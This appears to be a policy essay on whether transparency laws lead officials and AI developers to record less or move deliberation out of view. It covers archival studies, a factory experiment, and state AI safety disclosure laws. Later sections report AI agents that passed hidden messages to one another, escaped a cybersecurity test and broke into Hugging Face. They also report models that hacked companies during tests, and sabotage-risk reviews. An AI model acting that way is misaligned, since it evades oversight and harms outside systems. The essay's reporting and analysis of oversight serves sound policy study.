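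The archivists did not compare these committees with similar ones that no access law covered, which could have helped separate the Act's effects from changes in record-keeping fashion. They also examined only records that had reached the archives, so they could not count documents that officials had destroyed or never written. Their study makes a general collapse in record-keeping unlikely, but it does not rule out that the Act led committees to record less in their minutes.

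In May 1989 the Canadian Blood Committee, which dealt with policy on blood products, unanimously decided to destroy the recordings and transcripts of its executive meetings, and wrote down that it was doing so to prevent anyone from requesting them under the Act. The decision came to light in 1995, when a public inquiry into the blood system took the committee's records as evidence. The committee was clearly evading a law that had been in force for six years. Badgley and her colleagues accept that such tactics occur, but say that critics have not shown them to be widespread.

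### Publishing minutes that say little

Officials can also comply with a rule by publishing a nearly empty record. On 6 December 2024 the European Commission adopted two decisions requiring about 1,500 of its managers to publish their meetings with lobbyists, along with minutes of the arguments and conclusions. Transparency International EU says that previously only commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of departments had to publish their meetings. The group counted 5,813 published meetings under the new Commission, compared with 2,183 in a similar earlier period.

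In June 2025 the investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that many of the minutes were nearly empty, according to a summary by The Good Lobby (2025), which campaigns for open decision-making. One of the meetings was between Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, and Tim Cook, the chief executive of Apple. Some minutes recorded little more than that the participants had discussed "current affairs", and one set was 25 words long. The Commission also held more detailed confidential minutes, which it released only on request and with heavy redactions.

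This problem differs from the unminuted meetings in Northern Ireland. Commission officials apparently kept a useful record for themselves and wrote a bland one for the public, so staff still had the information. Citizens who knew how the system worked could also ask for the fuller version. In one request on the website AsktheEU, Hoedeman asked for the minutes of several meetings with technology companies, excluding "the summary minutes already in the public domain".

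There is little sign that the new rule made the records worse. In August 2018, before the rule existed, a Commission spokeswoman told Rettman that she had no statistics on whether commissioners usually kept minutes of lobby meetings. The public entry for one commissioner's meeting with Goldman Sachs said only "FINTECH/digital issues". Someone who filed eight requests about high-level lobby meetings in 2023 later complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission systematically failed to keep proper records. The public therefore seems to have gained many more records, most likely of about the same poor quality.

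Alberto Alemanno, a law professor quoted by The Good Lobby, thinks the real purpose of the new minutes is to entrench secrecy. Summaries would also be bland if busy officials wrote as little as the rule allowed, or if companies asked them to leave out commercial details. Comparing the confidential minutes from before and after December 2024 would be more informative. If those also became shorter, the rule would have led officials to write less for one another as well as for the public.

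The cases differ in whether they show a change after a rule or only evasion of a rule that already existed.

| Case | What happened to the record | Change after a rule, or evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| UK central government | Ministers reported a chill; researchers found no strong evidence | Neither shown; relies on interviews |
| Northern Ireland | Officials left some meetings unminuted | Evasion |
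| UK pandemic messages | Senior figures deleted chats | Evasion |
| Canadian committees | Minutes became shorter | Change, but the cause is unclear |
| Canadian Blood Committee | Members destroyed recordings | Evasion |
| European Commission | Officials published more minutes, many of them nearly empty | More records after the rule; no sign that they became blander |

### What workers hid from their managers

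FOI laws generally don't apply to private companies, but managers often observe their staff closely, and workers can respond as officials do. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in southern China that was then the world's second-largest mobile phone producer. Its managers had designed the floor so they could see every production line, and staff displayed each line's hourly output on a whiteboard.

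Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers for a month. Only three senior managers knew who they were. Their colleagues soon showed them faster ways to do the work and taught them to go back to the official method whenever a manager approached. For example, workers were supposed to attach a bar code sticker from a roll to a cover, fit the cover to a circuit board, and scan the finished boards later. They had found it much quicker to scan the stickers on the roll before attaching them, but they left the suggestion boxes empty.

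The whiteboard was as uninformative as bland minutes. One student noticed that it always showed the line exactly on target, and suspected that the worker responsible wrote down 240 units each hour without checking the computer. Another worker explained that managers would come over and complain if the figures didn't match the target. Workers thought it would take too long to convince managers that the workers' methods were better. They weren't hiding laziness, since they were paid by the shift and the line generally met its goals by the end of the day.

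Ten months later Bernstein returned to test what would happen if managers could see less. He had planned to increase observation, but when engineers hung a curtain between two lines to separate them, a worker remarked that she and her coworkers could be much more productive if the curtain went all the way around. So he put curtains around two randomly selected production lines for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so the experiment covered 4 of the factory's 32 comparable line-shifts.

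Output behind the curtains rose from an average of 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, while the other lines stayed at about 218. Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10–15%, but his estimates that adjust for lasting differences between lines are about 7–8%. The size of the effect is also quite uncertain because only two lines were behind curtains. In his most cautious check, the gain was about 21 units an hour, but a rough calculation from the standard error gives a range of 1% to 19%.

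The workers probably didn't produce more just because they knew researchers were studying them. The night shift believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, and its output rose too. Workers said it helped that they could fix small problems as they arose, try new methods before explaining them to managers, and avoid the effort of putting on a show. They also began to help at one another's stations, and they could see one another's methods more easily because nobody inside the curtain had to hide them.

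The experiment is the strongest evidence in this area that observation can make people conceal useful work, since Bernstein chose the lines at random and measured the results every hour. But it removed observation by managers, who could discipline workers, and didn't test public disclosure or a rule about records. Managers also kept their most useful information, because engineers could still track each line's output electronically and would have noticed within hours if a line had used its privacy to do less. In Prat's terms, the curtain hid the workers' actions but not the consequences. When an official gives private advice on a twenty-year infrastructure project, outsiders can't yet judge the result, so they may need the record of her advice.

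## What must AI developers disclose about their safety decisions?

A company that releases an AI model may not learn for months or years whether it judged the risks correctly. Until then, outsiders who want to evaluate the decision depend on what the company discloses about it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to publish a general description of how they manage risk and a summary of what they found when they assessed each model. None of these laws requires a developer to publish its safety deliberation, the discussion inside the company about whether a model's risks are acceptable and what to do about them.

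### What California makes developers publish

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for a policy framework instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law that followed, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure.

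AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Many questions that a company's safety staff discuss, such as whether a chatbot gives harmful advice to individual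 users, fall outside this definition.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles these risks. The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities become dangerous. It must also describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It could meet that requirement by stating that a safety committee reviews the test results before every release. It wouldn't have to disclose what the committee discussed about a particular model, or whether its members agreed.

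Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. The report can be part of a longer document, such as the system card that describes a model and its tests.

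The law doesn't expressly require the company to explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. It requires a justification only when a company makes a material change to its framework or redacts something. Readers can often work out why the company accepted the risk by comparing the results with the thresholds in the framework. But if a test gives an ambiguous result, somebody in the company has to decide which side of the threshold it falls on, and the company can summarise the result in its report without giving the argument for that decision, though a good summary would presumably include some of the reasoning.

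Under SB 53, a company can redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty to keep information covers only what the company removed from published documents. Like most freedom-of-information laws, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to take minutes. It also doesn't require companies to keep drafts or emails about a release.

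A large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If California's attorney general sued over such a statement, internal messages could become evidence of what the company believed at the time. Part of a safety deliberation could therefore become public in court, although no rule required the company to publish it.

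### What only officials see

Under SB 53, a model is deployed only once its developer makes it available to somebody else, so a company that uses a powerful model only for its own work doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office receives these summaries through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

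This is a limited form of confidential oversight. The office gets the company's summary of its own assessment, and the law doesn't expressly entitle it to the full assessment or to any record of the discussion. The duty covers "any assessment", so the office also depends on what the company chose to assess.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual harm, such as a death after somebody steals a model, so a company may not have to report a near miss. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

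The public doesn't see these reports either. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The law covers so few companies that the office may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

SB 53 lets some employees take more of the discussion outside the company. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. In a report, an employee could describe who objected to a release and how managers answered.

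The protection doesn't cover going to a journalist, and it might not cover an employee who merely lost an argument about a borderline test result. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Reports to the attorney general stay out of public records, though an anonymised summary is due each year from January 2027.

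### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027 and copies much of California's law, including its definitions of a large developer and a catastrophic risk. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Developers that want an alternative schedule for their internal-use summaries must agree on it with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, whereas in California they only have to inform the state.

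That office could make New York's law reach further than California's, because it can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include information about what happened after an incident. The office might use this power to ask companies for their reasons for a release. But the amended act has no whistleblower section, so it gives employees no protected way to report on a discussion.

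Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only one of the three that requires developers to hire an independent auditor. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or undergo an annual audit until January 2028. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

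The auditor is the outsider most likely to see a safety deliberation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, which requires it to follow its own framework. For example, if the framework requires a committee to review the adequacy of safeguards before each release, the auditor might reasonably ask for any minutes the committee kept.

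The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the law's requirements and the rationale for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff real authority over compliance. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the committee made the right decision, so a company could follow every step of its framework, release a dangerous model and still pass.

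A developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to officials, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one. The act exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one. Still, a private auditor that the developer chooses and pays may learn more about a safety decision than the state does. The law forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings.

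### When a company's own promises become binding

The largest developers published safety frameworks before any of these laws required it. California's legislature called this an industry best practice when it passed SB 53, but found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Under the law, a large developer now risks a penalty if it breaks its published framework.

When a company commits to more than the legal minimum, where it makes the commitment affects how California can enforce it. For example, a company might promise to admit an embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside the company and follows its safety work as it happens. The evaluator could hear discussions that no published report would reveal. If the promise was in the company's framework, California could penalise the company for keeping the evaluator out. If the company made it only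 in a speech or blog post, the state would probably have to show that the statement was materially misleading.

The company can also withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The public would then learn that the framework had changed and the company's stated reason, though not whether that was the real reason.

### What Congress might require

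The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The Act's requirements would vary with the size of the developer and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

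The bill would require an independent organisation to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That is a harder question than Illinois gives its auditors. To answer it, a reviewer would need the company's test results and its reasons, but not necessarily a record of who argued for what.

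The government would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

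A federal law could also replace the state ones. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Developers would then follow one set of rules. The public could learn more or less than it does now, depending on the final bill and especially on how much of the reviewers' work the government published.

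In September the bill's main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November committee hearing and a December floor vote on a combined AI package. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Keith (2026) explains in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that they will take control of the committee responsible for the bill in January. If Congress hasn't passed the bill by then, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Trahan is a Democrat, so the change of control doesn't necessarily end the effort. But on December 1 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI, and suggested that the states might move faster.

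The table compares the three laws and the bill.

| Instrument | What the public sees | What officials or reviewers see | When it applies | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework; summary of risk assessments at each release | Summaries of internal-use risks, usually every three months; incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 | Results and a few reasons |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | Results and a few reasons |
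| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted annual audit report | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours; auditors see whatever the audit reasonably requires | From January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Results and a few reasons; auditors may see some of the discussion |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Information about each model | Licensed reviewers assess safety protocols | Not law | Results; reviewers would probably also need reasons |

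### One release, from first test to published report

These documents can leave out most of a decision, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a large developer tests a new model and finds that it can help a beginner carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. Engineers add a filter, but 8 of 100 test requests still get through. Two members of the safety team want to delay the release, while the head of research thinks the remaining risk is small. The executives postpone the release for a month, and the engineers improve the filter until only 2 of 100 requests get through. The executives then release the model, although one of the two objectors still thinks 2 is too many.

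| Step | Public trace under California's law | Confidential trace |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests the model | Summary of the results, once it releases the model | None required at this stage |
| Staff begin using the model for their own work | None | Summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, sent to the state |
| Two safety staff object to the first filter | None | None, unless an employee reports a serious danger or a violation |
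| Executives postpone the release | None | None |
| Executives approve the release over one objection | None beyond the release itself | None, unless an employee reports a serious danger or a violation |
| The company publishes its transparency report | The report, with any redactions described | The company keeps the redacted text for five years |

The report might truthfully state that the company tested the model, improved its safeguards and found the remaining risk below its threshold. A reader wouldn't learn that the first filter failed four times as often, that the objections led to the delay, or that one of the people who knew the tests best still disagreed. The company could volunteer these facts, and some would reflect well on it, since the objections made the model safer.

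From 2028 an Illinois auditor might see more, but only while checking whether the company had followed its rules. If the framework didn't require the company to record objections, the auditor might not learn about the disagreement. If the executives had cancelled the release because of the objections, California's law wouldn't have required the company to publish a transparency report.

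## Do AI developers move safety discussions out of view when they must disclose them?

The executives in the invented example already met in private, so they had no public session to avoid. If a disclosure law changed their behaviour, it would more likely affect what they wrote down, who received a copy, and whether they asked a lawyer to join.

No study, court exhibit, audit, whistleblower account or company statement appears to show that an AI developer moved a safety discussion, or kept less detailed records of one, because of a duty to disclose. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because California's law has applied only since January 2026, Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, and a company that hid a discussion would leave little for outsiders to find. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it has a simpler explanation than avoiding disclosure.

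### Disappearing messages at OpenAI

The closest case involves three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to a safety researcher elsewhere. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff looked at their phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal messages with the outsider to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

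These researchers were worried about safety, and some used a channel that left no lasting record. But they were talking to an outsider, and they had most reason to hide the chats from people at OpenAI. No disclosure law seems to have played a part. The researchers resemble the workers in Bernstein's factory, who hid their methods from managers, more than they resemble a committee that avoids the public.

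In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI's staff used to disagree openly and that their own firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports OpenAI's reply that it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information and that it encourages "highly critical" internal debate. If the letter is right, employees may now put fewer objections in writing because they fear their employer, but the written record would not show whether this or fear of disclosure was the reason.

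Some employees still objected in writing. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The emails don't show how many other employees raised the same worry only by phone.

### What developers leave out of risk reports

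Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published reports on the risk that its models could sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It has also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read unredacted versions and comment on what the public can't see. METR reviewed one report in October 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, and another from February 2026, shortly after.

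In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR described the redactions as relatively small. They covered details such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR agreed that publishing these could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

Anthropic made five redactions in its 2026 sabotage risk report, labelling four as intellectual property and one as public safety. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that disclosing any of the five would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Commercial secrecy explains these redactions better than a wish to hide an argument among staff, and there is no obvious sign that redaction increased after the law took effect.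 But this compares only two reports from one company that volunteered for review.

Counting redactions also misses anything that a company never put in the report. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated check for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also said that a published test of whether the model could secretly complete side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR published both disclosures, but did not review whether Anthropic should have included everything it had shared privately in the report.

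A company that wanted to avoid disclosure could do so this way, because it doesn't have to mark a redaction for text it never wrote. A more ordinary explanation in this case is that METR asked more than two dozen questions and Anthropic answered them.

Outside review can remove disagreement from the published record. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR published both sets of numbers, but readers saw less of the argument that improved Anthropic's report.

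METR also interviewed key Anthropic employees for that review, asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, and read an internal team's critique of it. Anthropic prepared a redacted version of the critique, which suggests that the company meant others to read it. Outsiders can therefore learn about internal disagreement if the company cooperates, but such reviews don't happen every time. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that a trust that could request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 report had not done so.

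A published argument can also look weak because the company had no better one. METR (2026) reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR had also seen non-public material, but it based its agreement on evidence that emerged after the model's release. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was withholding a more convincing argument.

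The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI developers each year on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though the project's website gives the 2025 average as 41. Several things changed at once, so the drop may not mean that developers became less open.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made some of its criteria stricter, added new ones, and included four new companies, which scored between 14 and 32. The other nine averaged about 50, so if their average was near the overall mean in 2024, the new companies account for roughly half of the fall in the average score. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, which is a clearer sign of reluctance to disclose. But submitting a report was voluntary, California's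 law had not yet taken effect, and the companies were most secretive about training data and computing power.

Changes in how much detail system cards contain would be hard to interpret because developers run different tests on each new model. A card can get longer without including any more information about why the company decided to release the model.

### Lawsuits and legal advice

Developers also have to worry that lawsuits could expose what employees write to one another. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* that, in a case brought by news publishers, a court unsealed evidence in which OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that their products could replace journalism. The messages are not about catastrophic risk, but safety staff can infer from them that their own messages could become public too. The unsealed messages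 also show that some employees wrote candidly at companies that plaintiffs had strong reasons to sue.

Lawyers have published advice on keeping safety tests out of court. In red teaming, testers try to make an AI system misbehave. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, point out that good red teaming produces many documents, which an opponent in court could use to show that the company knew about a flaw. Companies therefore have a reason not to create those documents.

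Their solution relies on attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. They recommend that one team test the system for ordinary business purposes and another test it separately for legal risks, under the direction of outside lawyers. They also recommend sharing the second team's results with as few employees as possible. They borrow the idea from litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target, where a court protected a lawyer-directed investigation because the company had kept it separate from its business investigation.

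A disclosure duty makes this separation more attractive, because a company that discloses part of a privileged report to a regulator or the public may lose protection for the rest. If the lawyers' team finds ten weaknesses and the company publishes a summary of three, a plaintiff could argue that the company must hand over the material on the other seven. Eichen and colleagues say it is safest to disclose nothing from the privileged tests, or to keep the disclosure as minimal and general as possible. A company following this advice would base any required summary on the ordinary tests and keep the lawyers' findings apart.

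Keeping red-teaming results under legal privilege is the most plausible way a transparency requirement could change where a safety discussion happens inside a company. It could also make the model less safe, since the engineers who could fix a weakness might not be among the few people the lawyers allow to read about it. But Eichen and colleagues' advice doesn't show what companies do. They wrote it before California's law existed, their main concern was litigation, and they knew of no court that had ruled on privilege for AI red teaming.

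Privilege also has limits. It doesn't cover routine testing just because a lawyer attended. It protects communications rather than facts, so a plaintiff can still ask an employee under oath what the system did.

### Being candid about an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

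OpenAI's own report includes details that embarrass the company. OpenAI wrote that agents had been leaving one another messages since May in a system meant for distributing software, and that an internal team had noticed some of this by late May. On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator access to that system. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept using the system, and their heavy use crashed it on July 4. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents reached the public internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

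CNA reported in September that no general US rule required developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, which suggests that it was not trying to hide its mistakes.

But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Anthropic had three affected companies to consider. Both developers could have said less than they did, but neither could easily have kept what happened secret.

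Being candid about an incident is also different from disclosing the debate before a release. The decision of June 27 is the closest thing in OpenAI's report to a safety deliberation. The passage includes what the on-call staff advised, but not their reasons or whether anyone wanted to stop the test. The model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the company had no release decision to explain.

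Investigators can reconstruct an attack from logs without the cooperation of the people involved, but they can reconstruct a debate only if the participants kept notes or are willing to talk. Reporting an incident and publishing an internal objection also carry different legal risks. By the time a company reports an incident, the harm is known and the company can describe its repairs. If it publishes an objection that it overruled before a release, and the model later hurts somebody, it has given the victim's lawyers evidence that it knew about the danger.

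OpenAI kept the review of its own decision-making mostly separate from the published account. It said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and that lawyers had retained some of the outside experts who helped with the response. That arrangement is common after a security breach and may keep some of the experts' work privileged.

The outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's deliberations either. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at the company over three visits. In the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs were outside its scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information and commented on the draft. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed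 only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property.

In a footnote, METR says it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside researchers to investigate serious incidents in future. It says this concern affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. This is the clearest statement in the AI evidence that the prospect of publication changed what somebody wrote. However, METR was writing about OpenAI's agents, and it was trying to protect its access to companies rather than avoid scrutiny of its own decisions.

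Companies don't always get to comment on the text. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a private report each. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR. The private reports may well be franker than the public one, but they exist because the companies gave an outsider access, so they have not replaced a discussion that used to be public.

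### A government review that began in secret

The US government has created another private setting for safety discussions. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for examining AI models before release. Developers can give the government access to their models for up to thirty days. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. De Mooy adds that participation is legally voluntary, though companies may calculate that refusing would hurt them more than taking part.

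De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the details of some tests should stay classified. She objects that the public doesn't know which models qualify, how the government's review ends, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result. These are strong complaints about accountability, but they don't show that discussion moved out of public view, because the government designed the review as a closed process and no earlier public version existed. By contrast, members of the UN Security Council who talk in informal consultations could use a public meeting instead.

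De Mooy also cites reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that assesses AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. The administration's reported order made information secret that would previously have been public, but no transparency requirement seems to have prompted it.

The review could still draw safety discussions out of public view in future. A developer that has explained a difficult judgement to the government in private may see less need to explain it in public. Researchers could test for this by comparing published reports on models that went through the review with reports on similar models that did not. If the reports on reviewed models explained less, security concerns could also be the reason, since the government is most likely to examine the models whose details are most dangerous to publish.

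### Would a company respond like an international body?

When the EU Council's formal meetings became public, some ministers had reason to talk elsewhere. AI companies' safety committees have always been closed, and California's law doesn't change that. Displacement in the strict sense, where discussion leaves a meeting that has become public, therefore can't happen there yet. A company could still keep fewer notes or move a discussion from a documented meeting to a phone call.

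Whether disclosure laws push safety discussions out of view depends partly on whether an audience can punish individuals for what they say. A minister negotiating on camera answers to voters and rivals at home, who may object to each concession. The state laws don't require a developer to name the employee who objected or the executive who overruled her, so readers of a transparency report can blame only the company. Employees have more to fear from their managers than from these readers, and executives have more to fear from lawsuits that name them. In this respect, disclosure laws give people in companies less reason to hide their discussions than cameras give ministers.

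Competitors, investors, regulators and plaintiffs can all read what an AI company publishes. The company has a reason to keep technical details from competitors even if nobody there is embarrassed by them. Governments in trade talks also hide information from rivals, but their minutes generally contain less technical information to protect. A thin public report is therefore weaker evidence of evasion when it comes from an AI company than when it comes from a ministry.

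People in companies share offices and messaging systems, and their conversations are private by default, whereas Council ministers had to wait until lunch to talk privately. But a test of a dangerous capability produces data, code and instructions that dozens of people may need. Staff can argue about the results on the phone, but to fix a safety filter they have to write down which requests got through it. It would be much easier for them to stop recording their opinions than their results.

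A company can also easily settle a decision elsewhere and then approve it formally. Council members usually need broad agreement, so they use private talks to win one another over. Because a chief executive can overrule the safety team, executives have less need for a pre-meeting, but a formal safety committee can also approve a release without reopening the question.

The last condition is that outsiders are unlikely to learn what people said in private. A company has fewer potential leakers than 27 national delegations, and it can fire the ones it has. But a court can order the company to hand over messages, employees can go to the authorities, and from 2028 some auditors will be able to ask for files. If a lawsuit follows, an unrecorded conversation is much safer for the company than a written one, though witnesses may still have to describe it.

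Litigation could matter more than a disclosure law, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an executive would lose 10 if outsiders learned that she had dismissed a warning, and would lose 1 by holding the discussion by phone instead of in a meeting with minutes, because colleagues later forget what they agreed. If the chance of exposure is 5% for the call and 10% for the minutes, the call reduces her expected loss from exposure by only $0.05\times10=0.5$, so she holds the meeting. If a likely lawsuit raises the chance for the minutes to 40% and the chance for the call stays at 5%, the reduction is $0.35\times10=3.5$, so she calls instead.

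California's law requires summaries of risk assessments, not meeting minutes, so it probably does little to raise that 10% directly. It could do more indirectly, because an internal message that contradicts the published summary is riskier to keep if the attorney general could use it against the developer.

### What would show that the discussion had moved?

California's law covers only catastrophic risks, so researchers can look for its effect by comparing records on different risks within the same company. If the law led people to write less, they should have written less about biological weapons and cyberattacks after January 2026, relative to ordinary harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. If lawsuits are the main reason, the decline should appear in the subjects that people sue over, whether or not the law covers them.

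Researchers could also compare a developer that grows past the law's $500 million revenue threshold with one that stays below it. But growing companies also hire more lawyers and face more lawsuits, so the comparison within one company is probably more reliable.

| What displacement or thinner records would look like | Data that could reveal it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on catastrophic risk become shorter than minutes on other harms | Internal documents from before and after January 2026, obtained through lawsuits or audits | A change of minute-taker or software |
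| More catastrophic-risk work goes through lawyers | Lists of the documents that companies withhold as privileged in lawsuits | More lawsuits |
| Safety committees ask fewer questions while calls beforehand increase | Calendars and observation by embedded evaluators | More frequent releases |
| Public summaries become more alike while internal assessments remain distinct | Successive system cards and their unredacted versions | Shared templates |

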